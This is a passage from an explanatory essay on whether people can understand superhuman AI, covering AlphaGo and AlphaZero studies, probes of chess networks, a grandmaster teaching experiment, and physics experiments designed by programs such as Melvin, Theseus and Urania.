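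Conitzer's evidence that people may be near their limits is that quantum physics still lacks a good intuitive interpretation after a century. This is weak evidence for cognitive closure, because physicists can use a theory that they can't picture, as Vlerick and Boudry pointed out, and can also invent new things with it, such as the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm. The ants' trouble with the fungus is different, because nobody has found a way to teach an ant anything comparable to the germ theory of disease. A medieval farmer who lost his cattle to disease was as helpless as the ants, but people with the same kind of brain later discovered germs, and children now learn about them at school. The comparison with ants supports the incomprehensibility view only if some truths are impossible for us to learn, as germs are for ants, and not just undiscovered, as germs were in the farmer's time.

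### Would a superhuman power plant look familiar?

Another reason to expect a superhuman mind's work to make sense is that it would have to obey the same physical laws as ours. This idea appears in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry for an essay contest. Their forecast was that AI had only a 0.4 percent chance of being able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Sanders published an edited excerpt on a different question, how far people can foresee what a superintelligence would do. Sanders, in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, begins with energy. ("ANI" is artificial narrow intelligence, such as a chess program.)

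No machine can create energy, so a superintelligence would have to get it from the sun, the earth or the moon. It would have to move the energy to where it was needed, probably through branching networks like our grids and pipelines. It could not build a heat engine more efficient than the Carnot limit of 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures in kelvin. An engine running between steam at 800 and a river at 300 can convert at most 62.5 percent of the heat into work. Sanders suspects that any power plant a superintelligence built would be something humans had at least considered.

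He expects the same of factories. If asked how to make more paperclips, the machine would recommend good equipment, cheap metal and sites near energy and materials, much as a management consultant would. If asked to design a fusion plant, it would run imperfect simulations and plan experiments to learn what it still needed to know.

Sanders uses chess as a preview. AlphaZero learned without human games but rediscovered openings that humans had played for hundreds of years. He says that experts can understand most of its moves, and that many of the rest become clear after they play out a few variations. By "understand" he means that an expert can list advantages and disadvantages that make the move a leading candidate, not that the expert can say why AlphaZero preferred it to another good move. That is a fairly low standard, because a player could meet it and still be unable to choose the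 right move in a similar position.

He also stresses that AlphaZero is not all-powerful. He estimates its rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, so he thinks playing without its queen would lower its effective rating to about 1,500. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then have an expected score of more than 0.99 per game. This is an extrapolation, not a match result, and it concerns AlphaZero's power more than whether people can understand it.

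The physical argument works best where people already know the relevant laws. In 1862 Lord Kelvin argued that the sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because he knew of no energy source that could last longer. He was right that the sun has to conserve energy, but he did not know about nuclear reactions. An engineer of his time who visited a modern nuclear plant would have recognized the steam turbine but been baffled by the reactor. Sanders's list of energy sources could be incomplete in the same way, even if no known law is wrong.

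Unfamiliar reasoning could also produce a familiar product. An engineer may recognize every pipe in a power plant without knowing why the designer arranged the pipes that way. Physicists later had the same difficulty with some experiments that machines had designed using well-known laws.

Yudkowsky objected in a comment on the excerpt that chess is a poor guide to richer domains, where a weaker mind is at a greater disadvantage. He thought modern Russia could easily conquer the eleventh-century world, while no superintelligence could beat a short computer program at noughts and crosses. He placed chess between the two, but much closer to noughts and crosses.

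Go offers some support for Yudkowsky's prediction of more surprises in richer domains, since it is often said to allow far more strategies than chess. Another comment on Sanders's excerpt points out that the best Go programs adopted openings that human experts had thought bad, such as invading a corner very early. But human players then adopted the same openings, and they can gain some insight into a program's play by studying its output for a long time. Go is therefore better evidence that people would fail to predict a superhuman mind than that they would fail to learn from it.

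Another objection in the comments is that a superintelligence need not stick to ordinary factories, since living things are already built from molecular machines. If it built something like a cell instead, few engineers would find it familiar. Biologists have learned a great deal about cells, but this took thousands of people many decades, and their understanding is still incomplete.

### The sixteenth-century pupil

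Suppose someone tried to teach a person from the sixteenth century how a nuclear bomb works. The pupil would know about guns but not Newton's laws. A day's tour of a nuclear facility would be useless to him. He would need textbooks that explained each important concept in turn, and many people of his time would first have to learn to read and do arithmetic.

The central idea is not especially difficult for someone who has learned some chemistry and physics. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a certain kind of uranium atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If each split causes two others, the number of splits doubles at every stage. After about eighty doublings, roughly as many nuclei have split as there are in a kilogram of uranium, and all this takes less than a millionth of a second. A pupil who has understood this can also see why nothing happens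 in a very small piece of uranium, where most of the neutrons escape before they hit another nucleus. Applying the idea to a case the lesson did not cover shows that he has grasped it.

Nobody can carry out this experiment, but a similar one is possible. A teacher could find an illiterate adult today who knows no science and pay for their education up to university level. If such people regularly learned nuclear physics, that would be good evidence that even a very wide knowledge gap can be closed within one lifetime.

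The pupil's case would be less informative about a superhuman mind, because he lacks only knowledge, like the eleventh-century householder who had never seen an air conditioner. Comparing his position to ours with a superhuman mind assumes that we too would lack only knowledge, which is what the two sides disagree about. The pupil may be able to learn five centuries of discoveries because humans made them.

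The lessons would also not help anyone forecast a war between sixteenth-century England and the modern United States. Someone who had never heard of uranium could predict that the Americans would win just by knowing they were centuries ahead. Even if English scholars learned how the bomb works, they would still have no enriched uranium and no industry to produce it. The forecast depends on what each side can do when the war starts, whereas the pupil shows only what people can learn from a willing teacher over several years.

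Knowledge isn't enough for the stronger side either. In reply to Yudkowsky's example of Russia and the eleventh century, a commenter on Sanders's excerpt asked what would happen if the invaders were 200 people with modern knowledge and no equipment. They would understand many things that nobody else in the world did, but it is far from obvious that they would win.

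## What experts learned from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, from 2016

For about ten years, professional Go and chess players have been learning from programs much stronger than they are. These programs don't explain their moves in words, so players have had to work out the ideas from the moves, and researchers have searched the programs' neural networks for ideas that can be taught.

DeepMind, a company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, the first of these programs. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Positions are also harder to evaluate than in chess, because all stones have the same value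 and nobody can judge who is ahead by counting them.

### How the network guides the search

AlphaGo used two neural networks. DeepMind trained the first on 30 million positions from strong players' games, until it could estimate how likely a human was to play each move. The second learned from games the program played against itself, and estimated who would win from a given position.

The networks guided a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time instead of examining every move to the same depth. At the end of each line, the program evaluates the new position and uses the result to update the average value of every move that led there. To decide which move to explore next, it gives each one a score. Leaving out a constant, the score is

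V + P × √N / (1 + n),

where V is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of lines explored from this position, and n is the number that began with this move. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising to the network but that the search has hardly tried.

Suppose the program has explored 10,000 lines, 9,000 of them starting with a natural move to which the network gave a probability of 50 percent. That move has an average value of 0.52, and a small bonus for exploration raises its score to about 0.526. A strange move with a probability of 1 percent has been explored only nine times and has an average value of 0.45, but its bonus of 0.1 raises its score to 0.55, so the program explores it next. If the strange move turns out to be worth 0.60, the search will keep returning to it. The program finally plays the move it has explored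 most, which may be one to which the network gave a low probability.

AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, uses a single network both to assign probabilities to moves and to estimate the value of positions. It learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. As it plays itself, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its values to the results of the games. The network gradually learns to guess quickly what the search would take much longer to find.

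### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of the second game. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players had long used shoulder hits, but this one was on the fifth line from the edge. The usual advice was that pressing from so high up gives the opponent too much secure territory underneath.

Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that almost all the commentators said no human would play AlphaGo's move, and that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. DeepMind's engineers found that the program had put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative. One of the engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program".

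At first, some commentators thought the move was a blunder. Players now say the stone's influence over the center was worth more than the territory it gave away. VietNamNet's *Trí tuệ nhân tạo đã thông minh đến mức nào* adds that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The players' explanation makes sense, but the detail about the hundred moves is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a stone near the center has a good chance of becoming useful to one side or the other by the end of a long game. As with explanations of endgame moves, the test of the explanation is whether players can tell when a shoulder hit on the fifth line is good and when it is a mistake.

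Humans sometimes find such unlikely moves too. In the fourth game, which Lee won, he played a move with the same estimated probability, SMARTmania reports, and this time AlphaGo was unprepared for it.

### How Go players have changed

In 2017 an improved AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, Ke concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, beat that version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11, so that version was not very close to perfect play either.

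Go players could now learn from stronger programs, and researchers could measure whether they improved. Researchers usually judge a human move by using a strong engine to estimate how it affects the player's chance of winning. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how computers have affected elite players, describes a study by Choi and colleagues that used this approach. They found that move quality had been fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain leveled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

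This timing alone doesn't prove that the engine caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues found better evidence in the Korean army, where players who had no access to the software did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practice, but since military service is compulsory for most South Korean men, the comparison is unlikely to reflect only a difference in ambition.

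The players could have improved by memorizing good moves without grasping any new ideas. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a study that replayed three centuries of human games and found that people's moves increasingly matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero. The match rate rose steeply after 2017, as it would if people copied the program. The slower rise before then suggests that humans were already moving in the same direction without a machine to copy, so they were not as lost as Ke thought.

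*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Shin and colleagues also found a remarkable increase in new opening ideas between 2018 and 2021, along with better moves. *Computers and chess masters* reports that the novelty and the improvement went together, and takes this as a sign that players had devised strategies nobody had explored before. That may be right, but the first human to copy an engine's opening would also be playing something new. Memorized moves stop helping once the opponent plays something unexpected, so a stricter test would measure only how well people play after that point.

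### Searching AlphaZero for human ideas

In chess, researchers could test understanding more directly, because DeepMind let them look inside AlphaZero's network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, began *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) by asking whether the network had developed any of the concepts that human players use.

Their main tool was the probe, a simple formula used to detect a concept in the network's internal numbers. To test for king safety, for example, the researchers take a large set of positions, score each one for king safety with a formula from a conventional chess engine, and record the numbers that one layer of AlphaZero's network produces. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers choose the weights that best reproduce the scores, with a penalty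 that keeps most weights at zero, and then test the probe on other positions. They also try to predict the scores directly from the network's input, a description of the board. If the predictions from the internal numbers are more accurate, the network has probably computed something about king safety.

McGrath and colleagues tried to predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal numbers, at different layers and stages of training. The concepts ranged from passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop from advancing, to mobility and the evaluation of the whole position. Many were easier to predict from the internal numbers than from the board, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The researchers also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluations. They found that it relied mainly on the value of the pieces early in training, and that king safety and mobility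 became important only later. A second training run developed similarly.

This suggests that a machine left to itself need not develop concepts humans cannot recognize. We would also expect this on the shared-knowledge view, since AlphaZero plays by the same rules as humans and faces many of the same problems. But AlphaZero's development did not simply repeat the history of human chess, and the probes usually reconstructed the human concepts only in part.

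McGrath and colleagues point out that probes show correlation, not causation. A probe may find information about king safety that plays no part in AlphaZero's choice of move, just as a stranger might guess people's ages from their handwriting even if they weren't writing about age. This kind of probe can also find only concepts that somebody has thought to look for.

### Searching for ideas humans lack

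*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the first study, looked for concepts that humans had not thought of. To check whether there were any to find, the team first put positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions its internal numbers covered. In one late layer, the human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's games covered 8,269. The descriptions of the boards showed no such gap, so the extra directions did not come simply from a wider variety of positions.

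They then looked for concept vectors, directions in a neural network's internal numbers that correspond to an idea the network uses. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version might know something there that the weaker one did not. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several lines that it had rejected. A concept vector **v** has to satisfy

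**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at each step, where **z**⁺ holds the network's internal numbers in the preferred line and **z**⁻ holds those in a rejected line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the network had only three internal numbers, say (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one, the vector (0, 1, 0) would work, because it gives 5 and 3. Among the vectors that work, the method picks the one with the smallest entries overall, which makes most of them zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros satisfies the inequality as written, so a usable version must also require some difference between the lines.) For ideas about what to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

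This produced many vectors, most of them useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. This version chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Separately, they trained the earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that the benefit came from the concept and not just from studying with a stronger player. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

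The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, then from the main directions in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the better match no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

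The novelty test shows that an idea is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human games, but this doesn't prove that humans don't know the idea. Grandmasters might understand it but rarely get to use it, because their opponents avoid the positions where it works. The vector also has no name or description, so although Schut and colleagues could find positions that illustrated a concept, they had to guess what the positions had in common.

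### Four grandmasters take the test

They therefore taught the concepts by example, as chess coaches often do when they give students a set of puzzles on one theme. The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world title. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set.

In the first phase, a grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, but no explanation in words. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

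| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gave the same results as percentages, except that the fourth grandmaster's final score was 44 percent, or 7 of 16. The published paper gives that score as 7 of 15 but still lists the improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits the older figure. The correct improvement for 7 of 15 would be about 9 points.

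The numbers are very small. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If the lessons had made no difference and changed scores were as likely to rise as to fall, at least eight of the ten changed scores would still rise about one time in eighteen. The paper reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the standard error must be at least 0.32, because the total gain of eleven puzzles came from eight rises, three ties and two falls. The true average gain could then be from about 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles.

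The puzzles before and after the lesson were also different, because solving the same puzzle again would only show that the player remembered the answer. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, but with only four in each, one phase could easily have had harder puzzles.

Another possibility is that the grandmasters learned something more general. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player might start to reject the natural move and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players at this level are less open to it because they look for unusual ideas anyway. A control group could have settled the matter by studying equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the tested concepts, then trying the same final puzzles. The study included a similar control for its machine pupils but not for the grandmasters.

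The lessons that failed are also hard to interpret. Scores fell for two concepts, possibly because the second set of puzzles was harder or because the concepts were difficult to teach by example. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking, where a player rejects a simple move because he now expects a deep idea. Each lesson consisted of only four examples without explanation, so these failures are weak evidence that the concepts were too hard for the players to learn.

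Despite these reservations, this is one of the few experiments that tested whether people grasped an idea, in the sense used here. The grandmasters had to apply an idea from a superhuman program to new positions without the program's help. They probably did somewhat better than before, though none came close to a perfect score.

### The bishop that goes to the wrong square first

In one of the puzzles, for example, White is choosing a ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, which developed the piece and helped control the center. AlphaZero put it on g5 instead, where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had picked.

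White's bishop has taken two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one. This seems to waste time, but Black has used the time to advance a pawn in front of the square where the king will soon stand. After Black castles, White's knight captures on d4, a pawn takes the knight, and White's queen takes the pawn. On move 12 Black's knight moves to g4 and uncovers a bishop's attack on the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop capture the queen, and then takes the bishop. By the usual count a queen is worth nine points, and a knight and bishop together are worth six.

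White gets no quick checkmate from the sacrifice and keeps developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing, so the sacrifice works only because of the bishop's detour.

Human players already provoke pawn moves to create weaknesses, and they sometimes sacrifice a queen. The grandmaster was surprised to see the two ideas combined. Once someone points out the pawn on h6, a reasonably strong player can see what the detour was for. This fits the shared-knowledge view well. But the same player would have trouble judging that White is better in the final position, because that judgment depends on many further moves or on long experience of such positions.

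A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White moves the queen to d2 and prepares to sacrifice a pawn next to its own king. The grandmaster called part of the plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that the shared idea is to use weaknesses in the opponent's position to improve one's own pieces, but admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common or why they form a distinct concept. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

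### Why this move and not the other one?

Explaining why a move is good may not explain why it is better than the alternatives. After seeing the second puzzle's solution, the grandmaster said the queen on d2 keeps a black knight out of e4, protects a pawn, and might be better placed later. These are real advantages, but other moves probably had some too, so they don't show why this move was the best.

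The explanation of the bishop's detour is better because it compares the two moves. Whether the bishop goes to g5 first or straight to e3, it ends up on e3 with Black to move. The only difference is that after the detour Black's pawn is on h6, which turns a losing sacrifice into a good one. A player who understands this could also predict when the detour would be pointless, for example if Black could safely ignore the bishop.

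In another of the study's positions, White's queen and rooks are lined up against Black's king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook and keep attacking. AlphaZero moves the queen back to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues report that this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A player can easily see that the regrouping brings pieces to useful squares, but to understand why White should give up such a promising attack, they also need to know how Black would survive it.

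The lessons mostly showed the grandmasters AlphaZero's plan, not what was wrong with their own plans. Schut and colleagues suggest that future pupils could play their preferred move against AlphaZero and see how it replies. That would help when the pupil's move has a clear refutation. When two moves are almost equally good, there may be no short reason why one is slightly better, just as there may be no short reason why a win in a tablebase takes exactly the number of moves it does.

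Chess programs are poor at giving either kind of explanation. In a survey of the field, Björnsson (2024) argues that developers have concentrated on playing strength and neglected programs that can explain their decisions in human terms. Part of players' difficulty with engines may therefore come from a lack of good teachers.

### Do a network's later layers become alien?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reported less encouraging evidence about how much humans and machines share. They studied a different program, which plays at grandmaster level without any search and uses the type of network found in language models. They used probes, including a version of Schut's method, to look for six ideas that players learn from textbooks, such as controlling the center or placing a knight on a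 protected square deep in enemy territory.

In the early layers, the best probes were up to 85 percent accurate at identifying whether a position illustrated an idea. By the fifteenth of the network's eighteen layers, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50 and 65 percent, and guessing would achieve 50 percent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess as humans do, but that the later layers represent it in an alien way.

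The study shows that human concepts become harder to read in the network's later layers, but not that other concepts replace them. The later layers have to produce a move, and once the network has taken the knight into account, it may no longer need a separate record of it. The study also doesn't show that networks become less human as they improve, because it compared layers within one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones.

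Lomasov and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorized openings are useless. Experts picked 240 positions that illustrated the same six ideas. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. The paper reports a drop of 10 to 20 percent, but the accuracies it lists fell by only about 1 to 12 percentage points. The consistent decline suggests that what the network learned about, say, protected knights depends partly on the familiar patterns around them.

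The result is consistent with the grandmaster study, which found its new concepts in AlphaZero's late layers. If unfamiliar ideas are most common in those layers, familiar ones should be hardest to find there. But people may still easily learn an idea that is hard to detect with a probe. The probes in this study looked for six ideas chosen in advance, whereas the grandmasters only had to recognize a good plan.

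### Positions that people understand better

Humans sometimes understand more than the machine does. In a chess fortress, the weaker side can keep the stronger side out for good. Suppose locked pawns form a wall across the whole board. White has extra rooks but cannot get them through, and Black only moves the king back and forth. A beginner can see that neither side will ever make progress.

Stockfish, an engine rated about 800 points above the best human ever, can misjudge such positions badly. It counts the extra rooks and scores the position as winning for White, and it may not score it as a draw until its search gets close to the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game. Engines that rely more on neural networks can make the same mistake. Developers could probably fix it, but fortresses are rare, and the fix might make Stockfish slightly weaker in ordinary games.

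The beginner's argument covers every possible sequence of rook moves at once, because none of them opens the wall. The beginner can grasp this without calculating. Stockfish lacks that kind of understanding but still beats everyone, so superhuman results don't guarantee that a program can detect everything a human can. This is little comfort, since a world champion who knew every fortress in the books would still lose to Stockfish.

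Go engines turned out to have a blind spot that humans could exploit. Researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest engines. By playing enormous numbers of games, the program learned to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect until it was too late. The program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. After studying some of its games, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had worked on the research, used the same trick in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games against a top engine without a computer's help during play.

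## Physics experiments designed by machines, from 2016

Like chess and Go players, physicists now have to learn from programs that don't explain their output. Mario Krenn began writing programs that design experiments when he was a doctoral student in Vienna. He has described one case where he and his colleagues worked out why a strange design succeeded, and another where they could not do so after half a year of analysis. The underlying physics was well known in both cases, so on the shared-knowledge view, physicists should be able to understand both designs.

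### How Melvin finds an experiment

In late 2013, Krenn, his supervisor Anton Zeilinger and their colleagues wanted to entangle three photons, or particles of light. Entangled photons share a single quantum state, so measuring one determines the results of measuring the others. In the state they wanted, each photon could have the value 0, 1 or 2, and all three would always have the same value when measured. Physicists call this a three-dimensional GHZ state, after the initials of its inventors, who included Zeilinger. According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, the group spent weeks designing set-ups on blackboards, and none worked.

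Krenn then wrote a program called Melvin, which randomly combines lasers, crystals, beam splitters and other standard parts and calculates what each arrangement would produce. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) explains that each part changes the light's state according to a known formula, so the program only has to apply the formulas in order. Melvin found a working design within a few hours. In *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015) report that Melvin also adds useful groups of parts to its toolbox and can reuse them in more complicated designs. They call the resulting techniques "highly unfamiliar, but perfectly conceivable".

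Physicists can check Melvin's designs without trusting the program, by calculating the results with other software or on paper, or by building the experiments. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), a review by Krenn, Manuel Erhard and Zeilinger, reports that laboratories have built many of the designs.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes a case in which such a check showed that an expert was wrong. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used a later program, PyTheus, to look for a better way to entangle two photons that have never met. The design looked nothing like the method Zeilinger had proposed in 1993, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team at Nanjing University reported that it did.

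### The solution that looked like a bug

In early 2016, Krenn was going through Melvin's printouts in a Viennese café when he came across a design that seemed impossible. He had given the program two crystals. A laser shining through such a crystal occasionally produces a pair of photons, and here each pair was entangled in three dimensions. Krenn expected each crystal to contribute one pair, which would allow at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. This design reached ten, and he first thought the program had a bug.

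Krenn had overlooked that both pairs could come from the same crystal. Melvin had placed the crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits light paths and joins them again. The paths from the two crystals overlapped, so the photons that arrived could not be traced to either crystal. In quantum mechanics, indistinguishable possibilities combine into one state. The cases where one crystal produced both pairs therefore combined with the case where each produced one, giving more entanglement than Krenn had thought possible.

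Leonard Mandel and two colleagues had overlapped photon paths in this way in 1991, and Zeilinger's own group had done a related experiment in 1994. Even so, Krenn recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that he and Zeilinger needed a few days and a lot of discussion to recognize the technique. Krenn and Champion say that understanding such designs usually takes weeks, and the estimate in another of Krenn's papers is weeks or even months. The longer estimates may include the work of turning a recognized technique into a general method.

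Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues explain how they did that in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016), which appeared in a journal the following year. They changed Melvin's toolbox so that it could overlap the paths of several crystals directly, and removed other parts, such as beam splitters. The program still found highly entangled states. They then restricted it to photons with only two possible values, horizontal and vertical polarization, which made the designs simple enough to show the principle.

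The simplest version uses four crystals and four detectors, a, b, c and d. Crystal 1 sends a horizontal pair to a and c, and crystal 2 sends a horizontal pair to b and d. Crystal 3 sends a vertical pair to c and d, and crystal 4 sends a vertical pair to a and b. The laser is so weak that more than two pairs almost never appear at once.

If all four detectors register a photon, either crystals 1 and 2 fired or crystals 3 and 4 did, because no other two crystals reach all four detectors. Crystals 1 and 3, for example, would send two photons to c and none to b. The four photons must therefore be all horizontal or all vertical. Since nothing shows which pair of crystals fired, the photons are in an entangled state of both possibilities, although no single crystal produces entangled photons.

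Someone who has followed this can extend it without any quantum calculation. To give the photons a third possible value, we need another way to divide the four detectors into two pairs, and the only one left is a with d and b with c. Two more crystals and some devices to change the photons' values are enough. There is no fourth way, so with four photons the method stops at three dimensions. De Regt and Dieks's criterion requires this kind of ability.

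Krenn and colleagues extended the idea too far in their 2016 preprint when they claimed that six photons could form a GHZ state in five dimensions. Their arrangement has five layers of three crystals, and no two crystals serve the same pair of detectors. But three crystals from different layers can also reach all six detectors, and the photons then no longer have matching values. This happens, for example, when the crystals for a and b in the first layer, d and f in the second, and c and e in the third all emit photons. Six detectors can be divided into pairs in 15 ways, and the five layers account for only five of them.

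In 2017, Krenn, Xuemei Gu and Zeilinger showed that this method can produce perfect GHZ states of more than two dimensions with four photons only. The team had understood why the four-photon design works but still had to check what they inferred from it.

### Theseus and its graphs

While simplifying Melvin's surprising design, Krenn and his colleagues noticed that it resembled a graph, in the mathematical sense of dots joined by lines. They made graphs the basis of a new program, Theseus. Krenn and Champion say de Regt's work helped inspire Theseus, because they wanted designs that people could learn from and apply elsewhere.

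Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues explain the system in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (2020; published in a journal in 2021). Each dot represents a photon path, and each line represents a possible photon pair. The line's color shows the photons' values, and its weight, a number, shows how strongly that possibility contributes.

To find out how strongly a result appears when every detector registers one photon, we look for sets of lines that touch each dot exactly once. We multiply the weights within each set and add up the sets that give the same result. With four dots, the strength of the result "all photons have value 0" is

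w(ab) × w(cd) + w(ac) × w(bd) + w(ad) × w(bc),

where w(ab) is the weight of the line between a and b for that value. Weights can be negative, so two sets can cancel each other out.

Theseus starts with every possible line. For six photons with three values each, there are 15 pairs of dots and nine color combinations for each pair, so the first graph has 135 lines. The program adjusts the weights until the graph produces something very close to the desired state, then removes a line and adjusts the remaining weights. It repeats this until it cannot remove any more lines.

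In the six-photon case, this left a design that people could read. Three sets of three lines produce the three wanted results, and one unwanted set takes a line from each of the others. Theseus made the lines in the unwanted set weak. If each of these has a weight of 0.3 and the other lines have a weight of 1, each wanted set has one weak line and a strength of 0.3. The unwanted set has three weak lines, so its strength is 0.3³, or 0.027.

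Probabilities depend on the squares of these strengths, so the unwanted result turns up in about 0.3 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent if all the lines had equal weight. The wanted results also become about eleven times rarer. This design gets around the 2017 proof, which ruled out only perfect states. Krenn and colleagues could see, without running the program again, that weakening the unwanted sets would also work with more photons and more values.

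Another design solved a problem with signaling that an entangled pair is ready. Extra detectors are supposed to click when the pair comes out, but they can also click when nothing does, and this false signal is usually more likely because it needs fewer photons. Theseus found a graph with two ways to produce the false signal, with equal and opposite strengths, so they cancel. Krenn and colleagues say nobody had explored this idea. They understood it from the graph and extended it to entangled pairs of any dimension.

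Speed also matters, because Theseus has to solve the problem again each time it removes a line. On a standard set of 81 entangled states, an earlier search took 150 hours of processor time to find 51, while Theseus found its first 51 in less than 15 minutes.

Most of the people who say Theseus's designs are easy to understand built the program and know its graphs very well. Renato Renner, a physicist who reviewed the work, agreed that fewer lines make a solution easier to understand. But nobody seems to have tested physicists outside the group the way researchers tested grandmasters on AlphaZero's ideas. The best evidence that Krenn and colleagues understood the designs is that they applied the ideas to cases the program had not solved for them.

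### Better detectors that looked like a mess

Krenn next turned to a much larger experiment, LIGO, the American observatory that first detected a gravitational wave in 2015. LIGO splits a laser beam between two arms, each four kilometers long, and compares the light that comes back. A passing wave changes an arm's length by less than the width of a proton. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who had spent years improving LIGO, wanted to know whether a program could find a better layout.

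*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) estimates that ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts. A program cannot optimize all of them separately, so the team described a grid whose adjustable numbers determine the layout. Each cell has a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all light through is equivalent to no mirror, so changing the numbers can turn one layout into another. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463.

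Their program, Urania, starts with thousands of settings, many of them random. It repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the predicted sensitivity and removes parts that make no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or roughly 170 years on a single processor.

The team compared the results with Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. To make the comparison fair, they also let a computer tune more than 50 of Voyager's own settings for each task. The table shows the largest predicted gains in sensitivity:

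| Target | Frequencies (hertz) | Gain over tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose detector | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

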